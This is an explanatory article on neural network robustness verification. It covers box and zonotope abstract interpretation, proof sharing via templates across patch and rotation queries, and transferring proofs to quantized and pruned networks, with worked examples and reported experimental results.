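# Reusing neural network proofs across inputs and across pruned, quantized and approximated networks

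## What does a neural network proof consist of, and why does compression put it in doubt?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that proves statements about how a network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The standard application is image classification. An attacker can sometimes make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer by slightly changing an image it otherwise classifies correctly. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A verifier can prove that no change of a particular kind will cause this for a particular image. Such a proof takes a lot of computation and holds for one set of weights. Developers often compress a network before deploying it, by storing its weights at lower precision or removing some of them. This changes the weights, so the original proof may not hold for the compressed network.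 Research on proof transfer studies how much of the work of verifying the original network can be reused to verify the compressed one. It builds on proof sharing, which reuses one proof for other inputs to the same network.

### Networks and local robustness

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

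A classifier is locally robust at an input if it assigns the same class to every input in some neighbourhood of it. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) describes the general task as proving that a network's output N(z) has a given property for every input z in a given region around x. A query consists of one region and one property. The simplest kind of region, called an L∞ region, allows every pixel to change independently by at most a small amount ε.

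A region contains too many inputs to test one by one. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, consider an image of a handwritten 8 in which an attacker may brighten any of 84 nearly white pixels. If pixel intensities are stored as 64-bit numbers, the attacker can produce more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images.

### Proof by enclosure

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, handles all of these inputs at once. The verifier first encloses the input region in a shape that a manageable set of numbers can describe. It then computes a new shape that contains every output the first layer can produce from points in the old one, and does the same at each later layer. The shape at each layer is the query's abstract state at that layer. At the output, the verifier checks whether every point in the final shape has the required property. If so, every real output has it too, because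 the final shape contains all of them.

The rule that takes a shape through a layer is called an abstract transformer. For a layer f and a shape a, it must return a shape f#(a) that contains f(z) for every z in a. If the rule for each layer meets this condition, the rules applied in sequence meet it for the whole network, because each shape contains everything that can reach the next layer. A proof of this kind is therefore a sequence of shapes with a check at the end, and each shape depends on the weights of all the layers before it.

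The simplest shape is the box, which assigns each neuron an interval [l, u] independently of the others. The verifier computes the lower bound of a weighted sum by using l for each neuron with a positive weight and u for each neuron with a negative weight, and it does the reverse for the upper bound. ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

A zonotope also records how neurons vary together. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, write it as the set of points Mε + v, where v is the centre, M is a matrix, and ε is a vector of noise symbols that each range over [−1, 1]. Two neurons that depend on the same noise symbol rise and fall together or in opposition as it changes, so a zonotope keeps linear relations that a box discards. A weighted sum maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, with centre Wv + b and matrix WM. The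 interval of neuron i is vᵢ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of M.

ReLU is where zonotopes lose precision. If a neuron's interval lies entirely at or above zero, the output equals the input, and if it lies entirely at or below zero, the output is zero; both cases are exact. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU graph has a kink inside the interval, and the verifier encloses the graph in a slanted band instead. In the standard construction that Debbas and colleagues describe, the output is

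y = λx + μ + με′, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where ε′ is a fresh noise symbol. The lower edge of the band passes through the origin, and the upper edge joins the two end points of the graph. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, use the term unstable for a neuron whose interval has zero in its interior and stable for any other, and they identify ReLU layers as the main source of imprecision in these verifiers.

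### A proof worked by hand

A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The difference between the scores of its two classes is d = h1 − h2, and the network chooses the first class when d is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.3), the hidden values are 0.8 and 0.2, so d = 0.6. The query is whether d stays positive when each input moves by up to 0.1, that is, for x1 in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.2, 0.4].

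With boxes, the sum x1 + x2 lies in [0.6, 1.0] and the difference x1 − x2 lies in [0, 0.4]. Neither interval extends below zero, so ReLU leaves both unchanged, and h1 is in [0.6, 1.0] and h2 is in [0, 0.4]. The smallest possible h1 minus the largest possible h2 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so d is at least 0.2 everywhere in the region and the property holds. This 0.2 is the proven margin, the smallest gap that the proof guarantees between the correct class and any other.

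The true minimum of d is 0.4, which is larger than the box bound. Both hidden neurons are active throughout the region, so d = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, and x2 is at least 0.2. The box bound is loose because h1 reaches 0.6 only when x1 = 0.4, while h2 reaches 0.4 only when x1 = 0.6, and no single input does both. This overestimate is called the dependency problem (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). A zonotope avoids it here. With x1 = 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ and x2 = 0.3 + 0.1ε₂, the hidden neurons are 0.8 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ and 0.2 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₂. Subtracting the second from the first cancels ε₁ and leaves d = 0.6 + 0.2ε₂, which ranges over exactly [0.4, 0.8].

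Now suppose x1 can go down to 0.2 instead of 0.4. The true minimum of d is still 0.4, so the property still holds. But the boxes become h1 in [0.4, 1.0] and h2 in [0, 0.4], so the lower bound on d is 0 and the verifier cannot prove that d is positive. The zonotope is no longer exact either, because x1 − x2 now ranges over [−0.2, 0.4], which makes h2 unstable. The formulas above give λ = 2/3 and μ = 1/15, so the zonotope's range for h2 is about −0.13 to 0.4, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Its range for d is about [0.27, 0.87], which is wider than the true range but still proves that d is positive.

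The widened query illustrates how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. A sound verifier never certifies a false property. If it is also complete, it proves every true property, but an incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for some of them. Verification with boxes and zonotopes is incomplete, so a failed proof is not evidence that an adversarial example exists.

Complete verification can be very slow. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Fischer and colleagues point out, and Gehr and colleagues found that on networks with 1,200 neurons or more, the exact solver Reluplex took hours over properties that their enclosure method proved within a few minutes. Enclosures also trade precision against speed. Gehr and colleagues draw three shapes around the same four points in the plane: the box contains 9 points with integer coordinates, the zonotope 7, and a general polyhedron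 only 5, but operations on polyhedra are far slower. In their experiments on image classifiers, zonotopes proved substantially more properties than boxes. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) refined the zonotope approach into a verifier named DeepZ, the baseline in much of the work on proof reuse.

### Why one image can need hundreds of proofs

An L∞ region takes one query per image. Other threats do not fit a single convenient shape, so the verifier has to split them into many queries about the same image.

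In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in a small p × p square anywhere in the image. On an image of h × w pixels, the square has (h − p + 1)(w − p + 1) possible positions, and existing methods verify each one separately. For a 2 × 2 patch on a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this means 27 × 27 = 729 queries. In each query, four pixels can take any value from 0 to 1 and the other 780 keep their original values.

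An L0 attack changes a few pixels that need not be adjacent, so the number of queries grows combinatorially. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and so about 80 million sets of three. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) get about 64 million because they use 729 pixels instead of 784, but their conclusion that checking every set is impractical holds either way. They sampled 1,000 sets at random and, in a separate experiment, used all 1,140 sets of three from a 20-pixel block at the centre of the image.

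Rotating a digit by any angle between −5 and 5 degrees produces a curved set of images with no simple formula, so the verifier must enclose the set in a larger region before the first layer. One enclosure for the whole range of angles can be too coarse to prove anything, so verifiers split the range into short intervals and verify each one separately. Ugare and colleagues also split the brightness range to obtain tighter bounds. In their version of the brightness change, each pixel with intensity at least 1 − δ may take any value from its original intensity up to 1, while darker pixels stay fixed. With δ = 0.2, for example, a pixel at 0.85 may take any value in [0.85, 1], while a pixel at 0.6 cannot change.

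The queries in such a family have much in common. Any two patch positions leave at least 776 of the 784 pixels untouched, yet a conventional verifier starts again from the first layer for each position. This repetition makes it attractive to store a region at an intermediate layer (a template) and reuse its proof for other queries.

### What quantization and pruning do to a proof

Quantization stores each weight as a small integer. The relation between the two is

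real value = scale × (stored integer − zero point),

where the scale is the distance between neighbouring representable values and the zero point is the integer that stands for zero. To quantize a weight, one divides it by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero point, and clamps the result to the available range. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, a weight of 0.137 becomes the integer 7, which stands for 0.14. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so at this scale they cover real values from −2.56 to 2.54, and clamping would turn a weight of 3 into 2.54. Within the range, the rounding error is at most half the scale.

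Small errors in the weights can add up because a neuron sums many weighted inputs. If a neuron has 200 inputs between 0 and 1, and every weight is off by 0.01 in the same direction, its value before the ReLU can shift by up to 2. In their experiments, Ugare and colleagues round only the weights, and the software converts them back to floating-point numbers before computing with them. Other schemes also round the neurons' values and use integer arithmetic, which introduces steps into the function the network computes.

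Pruning removes weights, in effect setting them to zero. Ugare and colleagues repeatedly prune the smallest 10% of the weights in each layer except the convolutional layers, and they do not prune biases. Pruning usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and developers often train the network further to recover it. This fine-tuning can also change the weights that pruning left in place.

Either kind of compression changes the weights, and the old proof relies on them from its first step. In the worked example, the interval [0.6, 1.0] for h1 follows from the two weights of 1 in x1 + x2, and the bound on d follows from that interval. After the weights change, the stored bounds still hold for the original network, but they may not contain the values the modified network computes. The table shows what happens on the first input region when just one of the four hidden-layer weights is removed.

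| Weight removed | Modified neuron | d according to boxes | True range of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | [0.2, 1.0] | [0.4, 0.8] |
| x1 into h1 | h1 = ReLU(x2) | [−0.2, 0.4] | [−0.2, 0.4] |
| x2 into h1 | h1 = ReLU(x1) | [0, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.4] |
| x1 into h2 | h2 = ReLU(−x2) | [0.6, 1.0] | [0.6, 1.0] |
| x2 into h2 | h2 = ReLU(x1) | [0, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.4] |

Removing the weight from x1 into h1 makes the property false, because the network now assigns the input x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.2 to the other class. Removing either of the weights on x2 leaves the property true, but it can no longer be proved using boxes. Removing the weight from x1 into h2 triples the proven margin. The old proof is the same in all of these cases, so distinguishing between them requires some check of the modified network.

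Milder compression is not necessarily safer. According to *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?*, quantization can make a robust real-numbered network non-robust or a non-robust one robust, and robustness does not change monotonically with the number of bits. A network can therefore be robust on an input at one precision and fail on the same input at a higher one.

Developers often have several modified networks to check. Ugare and colleagues describe a deployment cycle in which developers train a network, produce approximate versions of it, compare their speed, accuracy and robustness, and optimize again if the data change after deployment. Developers mostly test robustness empirically at this stage, because verification takes a lot of computation and almost all existing verifiers start from scratch after even a slight change to the weights. In Ugare and colleagues'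 baseline tests with 2 × 2 patches on a 24-core machine, DeepZ took about 30 seconds per image for each quantized version of a 1,400-neuron MNIST network, and about 150 seconds for a convolutional network of 8,960 neurons on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At those rates, verifying 10,000 test images would take about three and a half days for each version of the first network and more than seventeen days for each version of the second.

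## How can one stored proof cover many inputs?

Two queries with different input regions can have similar abstract states a few layers into the network, and sometimes one state lies inside the other. The verifier then need not finish the inner query, because whatever it proved about the outer state holds for every point in the inner one. Fischer and colleagues built proof sharing on this observation. Their verifier stores a region at an intermediate layer, proves the property once from there to the output, and stops work on any later query whose abstract state falls inside the region.

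### Containment in the example network

A chosen layer k divides the network into a prefix, the layers up to and including k, and a suffix, the remaining layers. Query B is contained in query A at layer k if B's abstract state after the prefix is a subset of A's. Fischer and colleagues call this proof subsumption. This condition applies only at layer k, so B's input region need not lie inside A's.

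In the example network from the previous section, the first proof covered x1 in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.2, 0.4], and gave h1 in [0.6, 1.0] and h2 in [0, 0.4]. A new query has x1 in [0.45, 0.65] and x2 in [0.25, 0.35]. Neither input region contains the other, since the new one extends to x1 = 0.65 and the old one to x2 = 0.4. But in the hidden layer, the new query gives h1 in [0.7, 1.0] and h2 in [0.1, 0.4]. Both intervals lie inside the old ones, so the bound d ≥ 0.2 also holds for the new query.

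The property needs only d > 0, and the first proof left a margin, so the verifier can widen the stored region and still prove the property. For example, it can store the template h1 in [0.5, 1.1], h2 in [0, 0.45]. The smallest h1 minus the largest h2 is 0.05, so the template is valid, meaning the verifier can prove the property from it through the suffix. The new query falls well inside this template. A query with x1 in [0.45, 0.65] and x2 in [0.22, 0.42] also fits, since it gives h1 in [0.67, 1.07] and h2 in [0.03, 0.43], but it would not have fit inside the original intervals.

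A miss means only that the stored proof does not apply, so the property may still hold. For example, with x1 in [0.7, 0.8] and x2 in [0.3, 0.4], h1 ranges up to 1.2 and leaves the template, but direct verification gives d ≥ 0.5. After a miss, the verifier has to do the remaining work, which is one subtraction in this network and five layers of propagation in a seven-layer network with a template at layer 2.

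### How often containment occurs

Fischer and colleagues first measured containment without widening anything. They used boxes to verify an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, trained for robustness and 94% accurate. They picked 1,000 random images for which the verifier could prove robustness to uniform noise within an L∞ region of size ε. For each image, they sampled two positions of a 2 × 2 patch and checked whether the patch query's abstract state lay inside the noise query's.

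| Noise ε | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.40% | 72.85% | 77.65% | 81.75% | 82.70% |
| 0.2 | 62.85% | 77.05% | 82.40% | 86.05% | 86.60% |

The input regions themselves are not nested. A patch can turn a black pixel white, which noise of 0.1 cannot do, but the patch covers only four pixels, while the noise can change all 784.

The first layer can already bring most of the patch queries inside because a patch changes only four of the 784 inputs. Before the ReLU, noise of size ε moves a neuron by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of all its weights, while a patch moves it by at most the sum of the absolute values of four weights. With ε = 0.1, the patch interval is sure to lie inside the noise interval if those four weights make up less than a tenth of the total. If all 784 weights were equal, four would make up about half a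 percent. Real weights are uneven, and containment must hold for all 100 neurons, so some patches still fall outside.

Fischer and colleagues offer two conjectures for why containment rates rise in later layers. The first is that each layer's enclosure adds some imprecision, so the noise query's shape grows and contains more of its neighbours. The second is that sets of images may move closer together as the network turns pixel values into higher-level features. They observed this for the activation vectors of individual images with similar content, such as two similar handwritten digits. The measurement cannot separate the two causes, since both would raise the rate at later layers. The difference matters to a verifier because added imprecision makes containment more likely but also makes the property harder to prove.

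The sample was also favourable to containment because it included only images with a provable noise query. These made up 89.74% of the test set at ε = 0.1 and 81.40% at ε = 0.2.

### The optimization problem and the algorithm

A verifier facing r queries wants a few templates that catch as many of them as possible. Let Sᵢ be the abstract state of query i at layer k, and let m be the largest number of templates allowed. Fischer and colleagues state the problem as choosing a set 𝒯 of templates to

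maximize the number of queries i with Sᵢ ⊆ T for at least one T in 𝒯,

subject to |𝒯| ≤ m and every T in 𝒯 being valid.

The two parts conflict because a larger template contains more queries but also more points where the network might give the wrong answer. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible, because the validity constraint alone would require exact verification. Allowing several templates reduces the conflict, but building and searching them takes more computation.

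Given an image, its r queries and a layer k, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Build a set of valid templates at layer k. If this fails, verify every query in the ordinary way.
2. For each query, propagate the input region through the prefix to obtain its abstract state S.
3. Compare S with the templates one after another. If S lies inside one, certify the query and go on to the next.
4. If S lies inside none of them, propagate S through the suffix and check the property at the output, as an ordinary verifier would.

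The proof that this procedure is sound takes three steps.

1. Let z be any input in the region of a certified query. The verifier is sound, so the prefix maps z to a point p in S.
2. If S ⊆ T for some template T, then p is in T, and because T is valid, the suffix maps p to an output with the property.
3. If no template contained S, the verifier proved the property from S through the suffix, and p is in S, so the output has the property in this case too.

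These steps work however the templates were found, so the search can be arbitrarily rough, as long as a sound verifier proves each template before use.

The algorithm also certifies at least as many queries as the verifier it speeds up, provided that resuming from S gives the same result as an uninterrupted run. This holds whenever each abstract state depends only on the states at earlier layers, and it holds for all the verifiers Fischer and colleagues studied. For any other verifier, one can restart a missed query from the input, which takes longer. A more precise verifier could in principle prove larger templates and so certify queries on which the ordinary verifier fails, but Fischer and colleagues pursued only speed.

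### Why the templates are boxes

The comparison in step 3 happens for every query, so it must be fast. If the template is a box, the verifier computes the smallest box around S and compares the two boxes' lower and upper bounds for each neuron, which takes 400 comparisons in a layer of 200 neurons. Checking containment in a general zonotope can require listing its faces or corners, and their number grows very quickly with dimension. For the restricted polyhedra that some verifiers use, the check requires solving a linear program, which Fischer and colleagues considered too slow in practice.

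The verifier therefore propagates zonotopes, using the DeepZ rules, but stores each template as a box made up of the zonotope's interval for each neuron. Queries that match no template continue as zonotopes, so they lose no precision.

But boxing can make a template invalid. In the previous section, a zonotope proved d ≥ 0.27 for the wider query, where x1 goes down to 0.2. The box around that zonotope is h1 in [0.4, 1.0] and h2 in about [−0.13, 0.4]. From the box, the verifier can prove only d ≥ 0, which is not enough. Shrinking the box by a tenth around its centre gives h1 in [0.43, 0.97] and an upper bound of about 0.37 on h2, so d is at least 0.05 and the template is valid. The smaller box no longer contains the query that produced it, but it can still contain other queries.

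### Building templates for patches

To build templates for patch queries, Fischer and colleagues start from uniform noise, which had covered most patches in their first measurement. They apply the noise only to a fixed set of pixels, called a mask, and keep the other pixels at their original values. The procedure has four steps for each mask.

1. Search by repeated halving (binary search) for the largest ε at which the verifier can prove robustness to noise on the masked pixels.
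2. Take the abstract state of that noise query at layer k and replace it with the smallest box around it.
3. Search in the same way for the largest factor β by which the box can be scaled around its centre and still be valid.
4. Store the scaled box as a template.

The first proof in the example shows the third step. Its box is centred at h1 = 0.8, h2 = 0.2, with a half-width of 0.2 in both directions. After scaling by β, the lower bound on d is 0.6 − 0.4β, so any β below 1.5 gives a valid template. Scaling expands the box by the same factor in every direction and wastes some of the slack. With β = 1.4, for example, the interval for h2 extends down to −0.08, although ReLU outputs cannot be negative.

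Binary search assumes that a provable noise level stays provable when it is reduced. DeepZ does not guarantee this, because a smaller input region can occasionally produce a worse enclosure after a ReLU. The search may therefore miss the largest provable noise level. This can reduce containment but does not affect soundness, since the verifier has proved whatever the search stores.

The same noise query can also supply templates at several layers, because its propagation passes through all of them. The verifier repeats steps 2 to 4 at each chosen layer. It then compares a query with the template at the earliest layer and, if that template doesn't cover it, propagates the query to the next template layer and tries again.

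### Measured savings on patches

Fischer and colleagues tested the method on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with DeepZ as the baseline. For each dataset they trained two fully connected networks, one with seven layers of 200 neurons and one with nine layers of 500. They used interval bounds on patch perturbations in training to make the networks robust to the attack under test. For 2 × 2 patches, an MNIST image requires 729 queries and a CIFAR-10 image requires 961. The results below use one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3, both built from noise on the whole image. Times are averages per image.

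| Network | Queries proved | Queries inside a template | Images proved for all patches | DeepZ alone | With templates | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 × 200 | 97.0% | 94.1% | 81% | 2.10 s | 1.10 s | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 9 × 500 | 95.3% | 93.0% | 66% | 2.70 s | 1.32 s | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 200 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 29% | 3.28 s | 2.45 s | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 500 | 46.2% | 34.2% | 28% | 5.48 s | 4.48 s | 1.2 |

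For 3 × 3 patches the speedups were about 1.6 on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

The gap between the datasets comes largely from queries that the verifier could not prove. Any query inside a valid template is proved, so the containment rate cannot exceed the share of provable queries. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, DeepZ failed to prove 58% of the queries, and each of those required the template comparisons as well as a full pass through the network. The templates contained about 80% of the provable queries on that network and 97% on its MNIST counterpart.

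A template at a later layer catches more queries but leaves fewer layers to skip. On the smaller MNIST network, a template at layer 1 caught 18.6% of the queries, one at layer 2 caught 85.6% and one at layer 3 caught 94.1%, and the rate barely rose after that. On CIFAR-10 the rates for the same three layers were 0.1%, 27.1% and 33.7%. Although it caught fewer queries than layer 3, layer 2 was the fastest place for a single template on MNIST, at 1.15 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 a single template at layer 3 took 2.32 seconds and was faster than the combination of layers 2 and 3 that Fischer and colleagues went on to use for both datasets.

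They also compared the measured speedups on MNIST with those of an ideal template that covered every query. At layer 1, the ideal template would make verification 3.75 times as fast, but the real one made it only 1.08 times as fast. The ideal and real figures were 2.51 and 1.83 at layer 2, and 1.56 and 1.49 at layer 4. The rough template search therefore comes close to the maximum speedup at later layers, where that maximum is lower.

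Additional templates raised the containment rate slightly on patches but made verification slower. On MNIST, splitting the image into a 6 × 6 centre and a border, with one template for each, raised the containment rate from 94.1% to 94.6% but increased the time from 1.11 to 1.41 seconds. Four templates, one per quarter of the image, reached 95.0% but took 3.49 seconds, longer than the 2.14 seconds that DeepZ needed without templates.

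These results come from two fully connected architectures with one kind of training. Das and colleagues later found that containment rates vary widely with training method, dataset and layer, and that fixed templates at layers 2 and 3 can slow verification. Fischer and colleagues expected difficulties with convolutional networks, in which each early neuron takes input from only a small window of the image. A template can contain a query only if every neuron that varies in the query varies enough in the template. Fully connected layers help because each pixel influences every neuron. In a convolution, if a first-layer neuron takes input from a 3 × 3 window with equal weights, a 2 × 2 patch inside the window covers four of its nine weights, far more than the tenth that noise of 0.1 can absorb. Templates then work only at later layers that combine information from larger parts of the image,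 so fewer layers remain to skip.

### Templates for rotated images

Templates for geometric changes such as rotation need a different starting point from templates for patches. Patch queries about one image all contain the unchanged image, so it is natural to build templates from noise around that image. When each query covers a short interval of rotation angles, most of the regions do not contain the original image, and they need not overlap. Fischer and colleagues therefore divide the full range of angles into m equal parts, independently of the finer division into queries. They rotate the image to the middle of each part and build a template from noise around each rotated image.

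On the smaller MNIST network, the experiments covered rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction combined with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. A single template was enough to save time. With the rotation range split into four pieces, the verifier proved 73% of the images, 73.1% of the individual queries fell inside the template, and verification ran 1.6 times as fast as with DeepZ alone. With six pieces, the verifier proved 91% of the images, 91% of the queries fell inside the template, and the speedup was 2.4. Finer splitting raised the speedup to as much as 2.9. It makes each input region smaller, and so easier to prove and to contain, and it spreads the time spent building the template over more queries.

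When the range of rotations was widened to 40 degrees in either direction, with 200 queries per image, three templates were faster than one, because a strongly rotated digit can be too far from the upright one for a single template to cover both.

### Sharing between different images

Reusing proofs across images would matter more than reusing them within a single image, because a full verification effort covers a whole test set. According to Singh (2022), in *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification*, experts write roughly 10,000 to 100,000 specifications for a network, typically for test-set inputs.

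The soundness argument also holds when the template and the query come from different images, as long as both concern the same property. For example, a template from which the verifier has proved that "3" gets the highest score can't be used for an image of a 7. Fischer and colleagues report that containment does occur between queries about different images with similar content. They note that the optimization problem can be adapted by replacing the fixed list of queries with a distribution over inputs, so that the templates cover as many queries from future images as possible.

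Boxes that are large enough and still valid are hard to find. In the example network, the inputs (0.5, 0.3) and (0.95, 0.1) both belong to the first class, with d = 0.6 and d = 0.2. Their hidden values are (0.8, 0.2) and (1.05, 0.85). Any box containing both points also contains the point h1 = 0.8, h2 = 0.85, where d is negative, so no valid box template can cover both inputs, even without perturbation. A shape that kept the relation between h1 and h2 could cover both, but the containment check would again require a lot of computation. Covering a class may therefore take many boxes, and the four-template result on patches shows how quickly extra templates can use up the saving.

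In all the patch and rotation experiments, Fischer and colleagues built the templates from the image under test or from rotated copies of it. The speedups of 1.2 to 2.9 times therefore apply to sets of queries about a single image, and the experiments do not show how many templates a class would need.

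## What must be checked before an old proof counts for a changed network?

In proof sharing, the template and the query's abstract state come from the same network. Compression can change the weights on both sides of the template layer. New weights after this layer may invalidate the proof that leads from the template to the output, and new weights before it may change the values a query produces there. A sound transfer therefore needs one condition for the layers before the template layer and another for the layers after it.

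### The two conditions and why they suffice

Let P′ be the prefix of the modified network and Q′ its suffix, so the network computes Q′(P′(x)) for an input x. Let T be a template from the original network. The property holds for every input in a query's region I if two conditions are met.

1. Validity: the verifier proves the property from T through Q′.
2. Containment: the abstract state S′ that the verifier computes for I with P′ lies inside T.

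Ugare and colleagues prove this with the same argument that justifies proof sharing. Because the verifier is sound, for every input x in I, P′(x) lies in S′ and therefore in T. The proof from T through Q′ then guarantees that the output Q′(P′(x)) has the property.

This argument doesn't use the original weights, so once both conditions hold, soundness doesn't depend on where T came from or how similar the two networks are. The old proof only suggests a region worth trying, though a template from a very different network will rarely pass both checks. The layer that holds the template must also have the same neurons in both networks, since T lists one interval for each of them. Pruning preserves that list if it only sets individual weights to zero, but not if it deletes neurons from the layer.

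The verifier checks validity once for each template and modified network, and containment once for each query. Das and colleagues treat validity as the condition for correctness, separate from the conditions for speed, such as a high containment rate. Templates often fail the validity check. When Ugare and colleagues transferred slightly adjusted templates to quantized networks, 28% to 85% of the templates were valid, depending on the network and the precision.

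### When only one half of the network has changed

If the changes affect only the prefix, the template remains valid, because its validity depends only on the suffix. The verifier has to recompute each query's abstract state with the new prefix and compare it with the template, but it doesn't have to run the template through the suffix again.

If the changes affect only the suffix, every query still reaches the same abstract state at the template layer. A developer then needs only a record of which queries lay inside the template, and one new check that the template is still valid can certify them all. Suppose only the layers after the two templates that Fischer and colleagues used on their smaller MNIST network changed. If both templates remained valid, two runs through the suffix would certify every patch query inside them, about 686 of the 729 per image.

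Quantizing a whole network or pruning every layer changes the layers both before and after a stored template, so the verifier has to check both parts. If pruning skips the convolutional layers, the layers before a template stored among them stay the same unless fine-tuning changes them.

### Four changes to the example network

The example network from the earlier sections has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and d = h1 − h2, and the property is d > 0. The first input region has x1 in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.2, 0.4]. The stored template is h1 in [0.5, 1.1] and h2 in [0, 0.45], and the original suffix gives d ≥ 0.05 on it. The table shows four changes to this network, each made separately. "Fresh run" means box verification of the modified network from the input, without a template.

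| Change | Lower bound on d from the template | Query inside the template? | Lower bound on d from a fresh run | True minimum of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = ReLU(0.9·x1 + x2) | 0.05 | yes | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| d = 0.9·h1 − 1.1·h2 | −0.045 | yes | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| d = 0.5·h1 − 1.1·h2 | −0.245 | yes | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| h1 = ReLU(x1) | 0.05 | no | 0 | 0.2 |

The first change reduces the weight from x1 into h1 to 0.9. The smallest value of h1 becomes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.56 and the largest 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.94, while h2 stays in [0, 0.4]. Both intervals lie inside the template. The suffix hasn't changed, so the template is still valid and the old proof carries over.

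In the second row, only the output weights change, from 1 and −1 to 0.9 and −1.1. The query's abstract state is the same as before and still lies inside the template, but the template is no longer valid, because its worst corner gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.1 × 0.45 = −0.045. The query does not reach that corner. Its smallest h1 is 0.6 and its largest h2 is 0.4, so a fresh run gives 0.54 − 0.44 = 0.10 and proves the property. The template failed because it was wider than this query needed. Raising its lower limit on h1 from 0.5 to 0.56 would make it valid again, with a bound of 0.009, and it would still contain the query.

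A larger change to the output weights, to 0.5 and −1.1, makes the property false. At x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2, the hidden values are h1 = 0.8 and h2 = 0.4, so d = 0.40 − 0.44 = −0.04 and the network chooses the wrong class. The query still lies inside the old template, so a verifier that checked containment but not validity would certify a false property.

Skipping the containment check is just as dangerous. As the first section showed, removing the weight from x1 into h1 makes the property false, but the template stays valid because the suffix is unchanged. The query's new abstract state, with h1 in [0.2, 0.4], is no longer inside the template, so relying on the old containment check would wrongly certify the property.

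The last row of the table shows the network with the weight from x2 into h1 removed instead. Here h1 = ReLU(x1) lies in [0.4, 0.6], which extends below the template's lower limit of 0.5, so the transfer fails. A fresh run with boxes also fails, as in the first section. The property still holds, because x1 is at least as large as x2 throughout the region, so d = x1 − (x1 − x2) = x2, which is at least 0.2. A zonotope proves exactly this bound.

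A failed transfer therefore doesn't refute the property. In the table, a template fails the validity check once when the property is true and once when it is false. In another case, a query misses a valid template although the property is true. After a failure, the verifier continues through the modified suffix, as it does after a miss in proof sharing. If that also fails, only a more precise verifier or a counterexample can settle whether the property holds.

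### Whether part of a valid template is provable

If the verifier has proved the property from a template, the property holds throughout every smaller region inside it. A verifier that starts from one of those smaller regions will also prove the property if it uses boxes, but it may fail to do so with zonotopes.

Ugare and colleagues call an analyzer monotonic if R₁ ⊆ R₂ implies A(R₁) ⊆ A(R₂), where A(R) is the region the analyzer computes from R. Box propagation is monotonic because narrowing an input interval can't widen the interval of a weighted sum or of its ReLU. So every box inside a valid box template is also a valid template. A query inside the template would also have passed a fresh run, so the template saves time but doesn't let the verifier prove anything more. If a box template fails for the modified network, widening it can't make it valid.

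DeepZ is not monotonic because it draws a band with slope u/(u − l) around each unstable ReLU. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives this as the steepest slope at which such a band still covers the ReLU graph. The slope depends on l and u, so a smaller interval gets a band with a different slope, which may suit the rest of the network less well.

A suffix with one input neuron t is enough to show the effect. Let its next layer compute p = ReLU(t − 1) and q = ReLU(t), and let the difference between the class scores be d = p − 0.5q + 0.55. The true minimum of d is 0.05, at t = 1. Take the template t in [0, 2] and write t = 1 + ε, with ε between −1 and 1. The input to the first ReLU is ε itself, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the slope is 1/2 and the formulas from the first section give

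p = 0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25ε′,

d = 0.30 + 0.25ε′.

The terms in ε cancel because the band's slope of 1/2 matches the weight of −0.5 on q. The smallest possible d is 0.05, so the template is valid.

Now start from the smaller interval t in [0.5, 2], written as 1.25 + 0.75ε. The input to the first ReLU ranges over [−0.5, 1], and the slope rises to 2/3. The enclosure becomes

p ≈ 0.333 + 0.5ε + 0.167ε′,

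d ≈ 0.258 + 0.125ε + 0.167ε′.

The terms in ε no longer cancel completely, and the lower bound on d falls to about −0.033. DeepZ therefore proves the property on [0, 2] but fails to prove it on the smaller interval [0.5, 2]. The property still holds on [0.5, 2] because the proof for [0, 2] covers every point in it.

A verifier using DeepZ should keep the exact region it proved as the template, because the proof may fail when rerun on only part of that region. For the same reason, a template can certify a query on which a fresh DeepZ run would fail. If a template is invalid, a larger region may still succeed with DeepZ, whereas with boxes there is no point in trying one.

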